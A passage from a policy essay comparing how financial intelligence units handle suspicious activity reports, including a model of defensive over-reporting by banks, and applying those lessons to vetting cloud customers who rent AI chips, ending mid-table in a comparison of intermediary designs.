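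The units also send out different products. Germany's FIU sent out 67,024 analysis reports in 2025, about 25 times as many as FINTRAC's 2,730 disclosures. But a Canadian disclosure uses 187 incoming reports on average. The German unit received fewer than 400,000, so its analyses can't have averaged more than about six each unless it used the same reports repeatedly or drew heavily on earlier years. A typical German analysis must therefore be much closer to a single forwarded report than a typical Canadian disclosure, which is more like a case file.

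The dissemination share is much less meaningful where police have direct access to SARs, because a detective who has already found one doesn't need the FIU to send it.

A fairer comparison would take a random sample of SARs from each country, say 1,000 filed in the same month, and follow them for three years. It would count how many were read by an investigator, how many changed what the investigator did next, and how many customers were needlessly investigated. The police would have to record which reports they use, and they mostly do not.

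### Outcomes that nobody records

In 2021 Congress ordered the US Justice Department to produce roughly these statistics every year. They were to cover how often reports led to further steps such as a subpoena or warrant, how long it took for anyone to use a report, and the extent to which arrests and convictions were related to the reports.

The department sent its first report to the Treasury in January 2022, but GAO found that it contained none of the new statistics. It consisted mainly of descriptions by 12 agencies of how they used the reports, along with figures that FinCEN already had, some from GAO's earlier work.

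Officials gave GAO several reasons why the use of suspicious activity reports is hard to measure. An investigator may look through more than 100 reports in one case and find only some of them useful, and case-tracking systems do not record which report led to which piece of evidence. Court files rarely show which reports were used, because the reports are confidential and prosecutors seldom cite them. The law also does not define what it means to "use" a report. An agent who finds a suspect's second bank account through a report has clearly used it, but it is less clear whether an agent has used a report that told her nothing new.

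Officials said that reconstructing all this at the end of each case would cost too much with their existing systems. That is a reasonable objection to tracking every report, but it is much weaker against tracking a sample. Two agencies already kept simpler counts. IRS Criminal Investigation knew that reports had started 13 per cent of its investigations in fiscal 2020 and 2021, and the Secret Service had used reports in 313 investigations in 2020 and 275 in 2021.

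The Justice Department's report included neither count. The department had emailed requests to both agencies, the IRS and the Secret Service, but had no plan for following up. The IRS liaison responsible for replying had left, and Secret Service officials told GAO they knew of no request.

The department has since carried out GAO's two recommendations by surveying its agencies on what they could record and bringing in its statistical experts. According to GAO, the second annual report, on fiscal 2022, contained additional statistics and analysis. GAO says only that the department "may be able" to provide more in future, so it could still be some time before Congress gets the statistics it ordered.

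GAO also looked at Australia, Canada and Britain, which it chose because their units publish in English and work within broadly similar legal systems. It found that none of them published comprehensive statistics linking reports to legal outcomes. Britain came closest, with figures on the money that authorities stop after consent requests. This is probably because a consent request concerns a particular payment and forces a decision within days, so there is an outcome to record.

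When SARs piled up, the British unit moved staff from working with reporting entities to processing reports, and its officials told GAO that the quality of new SARs fell. FATF's 2018 evaluation also concluded that the lack of feedback appeared to severely harm the relevance and value of SARs. An FIU that responds to a backlog this way may clear it for a while and then receive worse reports.

### What the international comparisons add

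Transparency International's study of 20 countries, published in full as *Connecting the Dots* (Freigang, Marinoni and Subramaniam, 2026), covers all six units' countries except Australia. The study found problems with SAR quality, including defensive or low-value reporting, in at least 14 countries, among them Germany and the United States.

Investigators also use requested intelligence much more than unrequested intelligence (97 against three per cent at the extremes). Freigang and colleagues point out that both kinds come from the same underlying data, and attribute the gap to how and when the intelligence reaches an investigation. Some police forces have no procedure or tools for choosing among unrequested leads. Some FIUs send out so much low-priority material that the good leads are hard to find.

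But the two kinds also differ in what the FIU knew at the start. When the police ask about the tile importer, the analyst learns that somebody suspects him of a crime, but if she picks out his report herself, she has only the bank's suspicion and whatever she can add. Some of the gap may therefore come from weaker leads, as well as from police neglecting good ones.

The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) covers 23 European and neighbouring jurisdictions, but Britain is the only one of the six among them. Its reviewers split the key findings on financial intelligence from official evaluations into sentences, sorted these by theme and counted how often each theme appeared at each rating. Higher-rated jurisdictions tended to have better computer systems, wider access to other agencies' data and organised cooperation with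 the police. Lower-rated ones had poor or defensive SARs, particularly from outside the financial sector, and limited staff and feedback.

These findings are plausible, but they don't show what makes an FIU effective. The evaluators wrote those sentences to justify their ratings. If evaluators believe that good computer systems matter, they will mention them when they award a high rating, and a count of their sentences will show that highly rated jurisdictions have good computer systems. The review is a useful summary of what evaluators value, but testing whether they are right would require an outcome measured independently of the ratings.

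European units may become a little easier to compare once the Dutch switch to reporting suspicious transactions in 2027. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, also plans to coordinate its first joint analysis among national FIUs by the end of 2026, according to a headline on AMLP Forum's trade-news page *FATF summarises outcomes of the first FATF Plenary*. The analysis aims to find cross-border laundering patterns and bring national approaches closer together. Working on the same material will at least show analysts where their methods differ, but they will still depend on national police to learn what happened to the cases they pass on.

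### Why more reports can tell the police less

Defensive reporting is so widespread that it probably has a common cause. Takáts (2006) proposed one in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, using what he described as the first formal model of money-laundering enforcement. He published a later version in *The Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011.

In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction and learn whether it looks suspicious, but it never knows for certain whether the transaction is laundering. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows about its customer. If the bank doesn't report a transaction that later proves to be laundering, the government fines the bank. The bank cannot avoid the fine by arguing that the transaction looked harmless, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards how it looked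 at the time. If the bank reports an honest customer, it pays only the cost of the report.

A bank in this position has good reason to file when in doubt. Takáts showed when filing this way makes the reports worthless.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. Its compliance staff correctly judge 90 per cent of the laundering transfers and 90 per cent of the honest ones.

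| | Laundering | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Looks normal | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| **Total** | **100** | **900** | **1,000** |

If the bank reports only the 180 transfers that look suspicious, half of its reports concern laundering. Police who have time for 180 investigations can look into all of them and find 90 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the police can't tell which ones the bank found suspicious, so they have to choose 180 at random, and on average they find 18 launderers. They would do just as well picking 180 of the bank's transfers at random without any reports.

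Whether the bank reports everything depends on the fine. It will report a transfer when

*chance of laundering × chance that it comes to light × fine > cost of a report.*

Suppose a report costs 100 euros in staff time, and two per cent of unreported laundering eventually comes to light. Of the 820 transfers that look normal, ten are laundering, or one in 82. The chance that the bank will be liable for not reporting any one of them is therefore one in 82 times one in 50, or one in 4,100. If the fine is 200,000 euros, not reporting a transfer costs the bank about 49 euros on average, which is less than the cost of a report, so the bank doesn't report it. If the fine is a million euros, the average cost rises to about 244 euros, so the bank reports. Once the fine exceeds 410,000 euros, the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, even though it correctly believes that nearly all of the 820 are honest.

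The fine can also be too low. Suppose it costs 18 euros to examine a transfer. Examining all 1,000 and reporting 180 costs the bank 36,000 euros. Those reports include 90 cases of laundering, of which an average of 1.8 would otherwise have come to light and led to a fine. If the fine is below 20,000 euros, the bank spends less by examining nothing and paying the occasional fine.

In this example, fines between 20,000 and 410,000 euros produce useful reports. (The example holds police effort fixed. In Takáts's full model, the government also decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions.) As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this pattern an "information Laffer curve", after the idea that raising tax rates eventually reduces revenue.

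### Does the evidence fit?

Takáts compared the model with American figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines rose steeply, and AmSouth Bank alone paid $50 million. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But federal money-laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999, even though estimated laundering stayed roughly constant. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions seemed increasingly convinced they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

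All of this fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the September 2001 attacks. Reports also help with fraud and tax cases, which a count of money-laundering prosecutions leaves out. Takáts acknowledged that the evidence was scattered and offered his policy ideas as suggestions for debate.

More recent American figures are just as ambiguous. Between fiscal 2020 and 2025 the number of SARs doubled, while the share of IRS criminal investigations that began with one fell from 13 to 11.7 per cent. But nobody knows how many of the additional reports IRS agents would have found useful.

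A better test comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses detailed data from the Bank of Italy and the Italian FIU on inspections of banks and on the quantity and quality of their reports. It compares how reporting changed at inspected banks with how it changed elsewhere over the same period (a "difference-in-differences" method). Inspections caused banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, despite fears based on the crying-wolf theory.

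This is evidence against the view that pressure on banks yields only defensive reports. It can still fit Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting as long as the bank has been doing too little. The Italian banks may have been in that position, and the same could be true of the many Australian wealth managers that file no SARs. The Dutch bank that filed standard texts in bulk looks more like a bank under too much pressure. A single level of fines could easily be too low for some firms and too high for others.

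### Lower fines, or a charge for every report

Takáts suggests lowering the fines, or creating a safe harbour in which supervisors promise not to fine a bank that reports well for some period. Less obviously, he also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. Every weak report makes the others less informative, and a fee would make the bank pay for part of that harm. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the purpose is to change what banks file rather than to raise revenue.

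Changing one assumption at a time in the example shows how each remedy would work, and what could make matters worse.

| Change | Fine above which the bank reports everything |
|---|---|
| None | €410,000 |
| The government charges €100 per report | €820,000 |
| The bank misjudges 5% of transfers instead of 10% | €860,000 |
| Police uncover 4% of unreported laundering instead of 2% | €205,000 |
| Software cuts the cost of a report to €10 | €41,000 |

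The fee doubles the cost of a report, and so doubles the fine at which the bank stops being selective. Better judgement also raises that threshold, because the bank can be more confident that a normal-looking transfer is normal. This is a strong reason for FIUs to tell banks which reports were useful.

More intensive police work has the opposite effect. If the police uncover more unreported laundering, a bank is more likely to be fined for failing to report it, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder anyway. On this reasoning, the United States made a mistake when it raised fines after the 2001 attacks. The conclusion follows from treating banks as honest informants, who report transactions they don't believe are suspicious when penalties rise,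 rather than as culprits, whom heavier penalties may deter.

Fines also stop working if reporting is too cheap. If a report in the example cost less than 2.50 euros, any fine large enough to make the bank examine its transfers would also make it report all of them. Of these remedies, only a fee could then restore selective reporting. Governments usually try to make reporting easier, which is sensible for a small firm that has never filed but may be a mistake for a large bank that files automatically.

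A fee set too high would discourage good reports along with bad ones, and any fee would give firms that don't report another reason not to. Banks might also resent paying the government for information the law requires them to supply. Exempting a firm's first few reports each year would reduce some of these problems.

### Reports that nobody reads until later

The model depends heavily on assuming that police see only whether a report exists. A real SAR contains names, account numbers and at least some explanation, and it stays in a database for years. A report that was useless when it arrived may therefore help police later.

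In the example, ten of the launderers made transfers that looked normal, so a bank that reports selectively leaves them out. Suppose an informant leads a detective to suspect one of the ten two years later. He finds nothing about the man if the bank reported selectively, but if it reported everything, he can search for the name and find the transfer at once, without the other 999 reports getting in his way. American officials defend cash reports that nobody has opened with essentially this argument.

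The objection is right about searches that begin with a name, but the bank has to file an average of 82 reports to make one of those ten launderers findable, and 81 of them are about honest transfers. Investigators can also get the answer in other ways, such as a request to American banks under section 314(a), although that takes about two weeks.

A large store of weak reports helps much less in finding someone nobody suspects yet. An analyst with no name to search for has to decide which reports to read first, and she has to sort through reports on honest transfers, like the 810 in the model. Software can rank the reports only by what they contain, and the standard text that banks file to protect themselves contains very little information.

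Defensive reporting therefore does more damage to a buffer than to direct access. If the number of weak reports doubles, a detective in Leeds or Ohio who already has a name loses a few minutes to extra results. The Dutch FIU's matching software also starts from names, so it is hardly affected. But an analyst looking for new suspects has twice as many weak reports to sort through, and the police cannot find what she misses if the database is closed to them. A country that allows direct access can tolerate careless reporting, though bank customers suffer for it, but one that closes its database needs banks to report selectively. Banks are unlikely to do that if the country punishes them only for failing to file reports.

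## Who vets cloud compute customers now, and what an intermediary would add

American banks have had to report on their customers since the 1970s, but American cloud companies had no duty even to verify who was renting their AI chips when Egan and Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* in 2023. The US Commerce Department proposed such a duty in January 2024. More recently, Congress and the department have turned to export controls to regulate who may use chips remotely.

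### Why governments want to know who is renting

The most pressing reason to vet customers is that renting chips can get around export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a third country. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* ("The US tightens the screws on China. It will hurt them") recounts the Wall Street Journal's reporting on INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth around 100 million dollars. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it found the Chinese customer.

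Officials also worry about cyberattacks launched from rented servers. When the Commerce Department announced its 2024 proposal, Under Secretary Alan Estevez said it put foreign hackers "on notice" that the government was acting to keep them off American cloud infrastructure, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

The third concern is very large training runs. Egan and Heim argue that the most capable future models could help people carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, and that a government should know who is building them. Such models need so much computing power that most developers rent it, so a cloud provider may learn of a project before anyone else outside the developer does.

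Each aim calls for checks on different customers. A hacker may need only a few ordinary servers, so a government that wants to stop hackers has to check nearly every customer. Only a handful of companies carry out the largest training runs, so checks aimed at those runs would cover few customers. Export controls depend on who owns or controls the customer, though Egan and Heim argue that a Chinese firm's use of a few restricted chips would matter little strategically.

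### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews with cloud providers and the providers' privacy policies to work out what a provider can learn about a customer's computing job without inspecting its contents.

| Information | What it can show | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Who is renting | Yes | Often |
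| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The largest job the customer could have run | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | The type and size of the job, more precisely | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
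| Code, data and settings | What the customer is making | Normally not | |

The billing records are the most dependable, because a customer who understates the number of chips doesn't get them. From these records the provider can estimate the size of a job:

*operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds rented × share of capacity used*

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the customer uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the job takes about 10²⁵ operations. At the same rate of use, about 40,000 chips running for 75 days would reach 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The invoice doesn't show how much of the capacity the customer used, but the provider can assume 100 per cent to get an upper limit on the number of operations.

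A customer could stay below a threshold by training part of a model with one provider and continuing with another, much as the tile importer kept each deposit below 10,000 euros. Egan and Heim think this would be inconvenient, because developers want all their chips in one tightly connected cluster. But neither provider would see the whole job unless the two compared records.

Power use and network traffic help to show what kind of job a customer is running. Training keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the internet. A model that answers the public's questions constantly exchanges data with the outside world. Software trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs identified, with 95 per cent accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model was running. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers mostly ran the jobs in such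 studies themselves, under more uniform conditions than a provider would meet. They also think that even a five per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator.

None of this reveals the customer's purpose. A model that designs vaccines and one that designs toxins could show similar power use. Providers can ask customers what they are doing, but they can't normally inspect the code or data to check the answer, and some sell "confidential computing", which hides a job even from the provider. Heim and colleagues suggest that the same technology might eventually let a customer prove a single fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

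### What is law and what is only proposed

The table gives the American position in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it would do or does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule | Make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report large training runs | Proposed in January 2024, not final in March 2025 |
| Export rule for H200-class chips | Requires checks on remote users as a condition of export licences for China and Macau | In force since 15 January 2026 |
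| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips | The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November |
| Interim rule on remote access | Tightens controls on access to advanced chips through third countries | Issued on 16 November 2026 |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Restrict China's access to chips and chip-making equipment | Cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill, not yet law |

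The 2024 proposal came closest to the rules for banks. According to National Law Review, it would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes and report any foreigner they knew to be training a large model that could help in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could also have restricted service to particular foreigners or countries. The reports would have gone straight to Commerce, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

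Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposed rule to two presidential orders, a 2021 order on cyberattacks and Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed much of the original basis for the requirement to report training runs. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, lists the rule as not finalised but relies on a copy from March 2025.

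Export controls only partly cover the rental of computing power. For nearly 20 years, cloud companies have worked on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, according to Mondaq. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has tried since 2009 to clarify how they apply to the internet, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. In July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still advised that American controls did not generally stop a data centre abroad from renting restricted chips to Chinese companies. However, remote access to controlled technology can count as an export, and Americans who support certain activities may need a licence.

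The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, covers only part of this market. It lets exporters ask for case-by-case permission to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. An exporter must describe to the bureau how the buyer will keep out prohibited remote users, and list any intended remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in any of eight places, including China and Russia. These checks are conditions for selling chips and do not place a general duty on cloud companies. They may also apply to few sales, because Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia says it has stopped selling licensed H200 chips.

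The November rule could matter more. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round export restrictions through data centres in third countries, while allowing legitimate commercial use. The article does not describe the checks that a cloud provider must make. It is also unclear how the rule fits with the case for the Remote Access Security Act. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025), who is one of the bill's sponsors, argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence when "bad actors" used American chips remotely to train models. If that was right, BIS must be relying on some other power or may face a challenge in court.

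The House passed the act by 369 votes to 22. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under American jurisdiction where national security requires it. According to Freshfields, the act covers providers who are merely negligent about whether a foreigner is using the item remotely. It leaves BIS to choose the chips, countries and licence requirements.

Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three other chip bills to the defence package. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary, the bills would keep chips and equipment from reaching China and require tags that show which country an exported chip goes to. A tag could show that INF Tech's chips were in Indonesia but not who was renting them.

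Nvidia has also begun vetting customers. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, it has told them that it won't sell chips to anyone who rents more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies. To comply, a data centre has to know who its tenants are and who owns them.

### Egan and Heim's checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim would exempt most cloud customers from their checks, which would apply only above a set amount of computing, initially about the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

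1. The provider adds up the chip-hours each customer buys, with warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
2. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider verifies the company, its directors and its real owners, and asks what the computing is for. If the customer gets there without these checks, the provider cuts off access.
3. The provider compares the customer with "high-risk" profiles that the government has defined.
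4. It reports any match to the government, where a new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. The government could order the provider to pause or end the service.
5. It keeps records and watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

In 2023 this threshold would have covered only a handful of models. But Egan and Heim expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, the largest projects three years later would use eight to 64 times as much computing. A fixed threshold would soon cover many ordinary companies, so the scheme includes regular reviews.

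Some of the suggested warning signs need no judgement, such as a customer's presence on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties. For others, a provider might have to decide whether a company's board has "significant ties" to a country of concern, whether the source of its money is clear, or whether it wants far more computing than other leading developers use. An honest company could show one of these signs simply because it is ambitious.

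Egan and Heim draw heavily on banking and suggest that the new unit use FinCEN's expertise. They note that banks' compliance was poor until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting, and conclude that regulators should be willing to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations. But heavy penalties could tempt providers to report any customer they were unsure about, as banks do in Takáts's model.

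### The provider as intermediary

Heim and colleagues call the provider itself an "intermediary". They give it four possible roles: securing its customers' models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and cutting off those who break the rules. Like Egan and Heim, they would concentrate on the few companies that work at the largest scale. They would extend the checks to American customers, while the 2024 proposal covered foreign ones.

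In their scheme, a provider could limit its reports to cases where it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending the government all its measurements. Banks apply almost exactly the same test. Suppose a customer says it is training several small models, but the traffic between its chips suggests a single very large one. The provider could ask for an explanation and report the customer only if the answer was unconvincing. For foreign customers in friendly countries, it might report to the customer's own government instead of the US government.

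This arrangement keeps most customers' data out of government files, but it depends on the provider's honesty. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider may belong to the same company as the developer it is supposed to check, or have close financial ties to it, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. The provider and developer would both profit from fast progress, so they would have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". The paper suggests outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and possibly licences for providers.

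More recent proposals focus on BIS's powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urges senators to pass the act. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If the act passes, BIS will write the rules and decide on any licences.

Heim and colleagues would let cloud providers filter their own customers, while Egan and Heim would have providers refer high-risk customers directly to the government. Neither paper proposes a separate body modelled on an FIU.

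### What a separate intermediary would do

A compute-vetting intermediary would judge customers in place of the provider and withhold their files from the regulator. For each large order, it would receive the customer's identity documents, owners' names, source of funds and stated purpose, along with the number of chips and hours ordered. The provider could add basic usage data while the job ran. The intermediary would also need the government's lists of prohibited customers, but not normally the customer's code or training data.

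It could reach one of three conclusions.

| Conclusion | When it applies | What the provider learns | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | The customer meets the rules | It may supply up to a stated amount | Only the total number of clearances |
| Refused | The customer fails a fixed rule or won't identify its owners | It may not supply the customer | That a refusal occurred, and under which rule |
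| Referred | There are grounds to suspect a specific violation | Whether to wait or go ahead | The customer's name and the suspected violation |

Even after a referral, the regulator would have to use its own legal powers to see the documents, as American investigators do after a match under section 314(a).

Suppose a drug-discovery company in Rotterdam wants enough chips in Virginia to cross the threshold, and part of its money comes from a Singapore investment fund with no named owner. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the unclear funding could make the company high-risk, and the Commerce Department would receive a report about it. With an intermediary, the company would show the fund's papers to the intermediary's staff instead. If the fund belonged to a teachers' pension scheme, the staff would clear the order, and the department would never learn that the company had placed it. They would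 refuse the order or refer the company if the fund's owner was a firm on the Entity List.

An FIU usually hears about a customer after a bank becomes suspicious, whereas the intermediary would examine every large customer before the work began. The nearest banking parallel to this advance check is Britain's consent regime. The intermediary should also have far fewer cases than an FIU, at least if it checks only the largest orders. BIS expected its January rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, which is a rough guide to the scale of advanced-chip licensing.

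The January rule already includes a narrow version of this kind of body. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and certify that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has stated. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. BIS can rely on the laboratory's certificate instead of testing the chips itself, but the exporter must still give BIS a list naming the remote users in the eight places.

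An outside body's opinion of a customer will always be harder to trust than a certificate for a chip. Another laboratory can repeat a test of the chip's speed, but a customer that lies about its owners might fool a second examiner with the same forged papers.

### Providers, privacy and national security

Providers objected to the 2024 proposal partly because of its breadth. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, called it potentially burdensome and noted that it would cover proxy and domain-name services, which have little to do with training AI. The trade group i2Coalition stressed in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses. An intermediary could spare each of them the cost of a separate compliance department, but it would help less if they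 still had to collect all the documents and wait for an answer on every order.

An intermediary would also see a customer's orders from several providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information so that nobody can split a large project among them, but they warn that antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another. They suggest cryptography that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest. An intermediary could make the comparison more simply, without providers having to reveal their customers to competitors.

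The privacy argument is weaker for cloud providers than for banks, at least for the largest customers. Heim and colleagues point out that these customers are mostly companies, while Europe's data protection law chiefly protects individuals. A company that trains a model has trade secrets to protect, but it doesn't have the same privacy interest as an innocent man whose payments to his daughter are stored in a police database. The argument is much stronger if the checks cover everyone who rents a server. Heim and colleagues note that critics said the 2024 proposal would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American providers while doing little to stop cyberattacks.

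Foreign customers also have reason to worry that the US government will obtain their data from American cloud providers. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 it used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. The US government could also demand files from an American intermediary, unless the law barred the intermediary from disclosing them, as Canadian law bars FINTRAC.

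From a security official's point of view, an intermediary that reports only its conclusions would withhold useful information. Egan and Heim value direct reports partly because the government could use them to spot new trends and learn about the industry. Anonymous totals, which Heim and colleagues also suggest, could provide some of this information, but they would not help an intelligence agency compare a customer's directors with people it was already watching.

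The agency could send the intermediary those people's names, but then outsiders would learn whom it was investigating. If it kept the names to itself, the intermediary might clear a customer whom the government already had good reason to suspect.

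## Designing a compute-vetting intermediary from the banking record

If the regulator could search the intermediary's files, it would not have to worry that the intermediary had cleared one of its suspects. But the intermediary would then protect customers only about as well as FinCEN does. The designer of such a body has to decide who may search its files, what test a case must pass before the regulator hears of it, how many cases its staff can examine, whether the regulator must report back on results, and who audits access. Banking offers evidence on all five, though some of it applies to compute better than the rest.

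### Who may search the files

This choice explains most of the difference between FINTRAC and FinCEN, both administrative units. It applies almost unchanged to compute because it concerns the law on access and has little to do with finance. The statute should bar every outside agency from searching the files, so that giving one access would require an act of Congress rather than a memorandum. It should also forbid bulk copies, which FinCEN struggled to track.

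A ban on searching is not enough if officials can ask for the documents. The federal rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, published in the eCFR, requires American banks to keep the documents behind each SAR for five years and give them to FinCEN or a law-enforcement agency on request. With a similar right, a compute regulator could request one customer's file after another, and the ban would protect only the customers officials hadn't thought to ask about.

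Several recent proposals would give the government access to customer information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have regulators inspect cloud providers' customer records and usage logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) would let private auditors vet chip buyers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would still receive a report on every buyer above a threshold, including who owns the buyer and how it intends to use the chips.

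Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* contains the closest existing proposal to a buffer. Importers of certain goods would hire private auditors, who would inspect the goods and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. For AI chips, the auditors would mainly check that the chips had not moved to an illegal location, and would not normally have to work out who was renting them.

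### Asking questions instead of sharing a database

Under Section 314(a), American investigators name a suspect and banks report only matches. A similar rule could let BIS check whether a suspect appears in the intermediary's files without giving it access to them. BIS could send the intermediary the name of a director it suspected of working for a Chinese military supplier. The intermediary would search its files and reply only if it found him, naming the customer and the provider. BIS would still need a subpoena or other legal order to see the documents.

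This would work better for compute than for banking in one respect. A section 314(a) request goes to thousands of compliance departments, but a compute request would go to one office, where a few employees with security clearances could handle it. That would largely meet an intelligence agency's objection to naming its suspects to outsiders.

The intermediary could also keep the names and check every new order against them, as the Dutch FIU's software does with police lists. FinCEN (2025) asks banks to look back 12 months for accounts and six months for other transactions, which misses anyone who becomes a customer after the search.

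Both methods can find only customers whom someone already suspects. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the regulator has good grounds for asking, as the disputed requests about American unions suggest. The intermediary should therefore be able to refuse a request and keep the stated reason where an outside auditor can read it.

Cloud providers could also ask one another about customers. Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets banks share information about suspected laundering or terrorism, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* reports that the Treasury extended this to suspected fraud in June 2026. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar platform for cloud providers, because a customer can spread its work among several of them. But the banking scheme is voluntary, and in fiscal 2025 about 7,200 institutions had registered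 for it and some 65,480 SARs mentioned it, according to FinCEN. That is 1.4 per cent of all SARs. A voluntary scheme for compute could leave gaps that an evasive customer would look for.

### What test triggers disclosure

Canada's test, which ties disclosure to a listed offence, is a better model for a compute-vetting intermediary than the looser Dutch test of investigative interest. Under the Dutch test, a regulator could claim an interest in almost any large AI project.

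The American test for when banks must report a transaction would work badly for cloud providers. A bank must report a transaction if, among other things, it is unusual for that customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. That makes some sense for a tile importer, because banks have seen thousands of small importers. Nobody has a comparable picture of a normal AI company. A start-up that orders 20 times as many chips as last year may have just raised money from investors.

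The test should therefore name specific violations, such as hiding an owner who is on the Entity List, renting chips for a prohibited company, or lying about the purpose of a large job. Company registers can settle some of these, which makes the decision firmer than most about laundering. Others depend on what the customer says about itself, and NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that people who intend to evade export controls will not admit it.

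Avellar and Grunewald rate deeper identity checks as moderately effective and comparing the customer's stated use with its line of business as weak. Both ratings are based on their own judgement, not tests. A buyer can get around the comparison by setting up or acquiring a company whose business would justify a large order.

Two more features of the Canadian law are worth copying. A duty to disclose every case that meets the test would stop an intermediary from withholding cases against a customer whose fees it wanted. Listing the violations in the statute would mean that the government could expand the list only in public.

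### How many cases staff can examine

A good test does nothing for files that nobody opens, as the German backlog showed.

In an invented example, cloud providers have 20,000 customers, of whom 20 are illicit. The providers flag 90 per cent of the illicit customers and two per cent of the rest, which produces 18 correct flags and about 400 false alarms. Only about four per cent of the flags are right, even though the providers judge 98 per cent of honest customers correctly.

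The intermediary examines the flagged customers and passes on 80 per cent of the illicit ones and five per cent of the honest ones. If errors are independent, so that a customer who fools one examiner is no more likely than any other to fool the next, the regulator receives referrals for about 14 illicit and 20 honest customers, and about 42 per cent of referrals are right. But the intermediary drops about four illicit customers whom the providers had caught, and the providers had already missed two others.

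The table compares this with three other arrangements. In each, whoever examines a file is as accurate as the intermediary.

| Arrangement | Illicit customers identified | Illicit customers missed | Honest customers whose files the regulator can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator examines all flags itself | 14 | 6 | 400 |
| Intermediary at full capacity | 14 | 6 | 20 |
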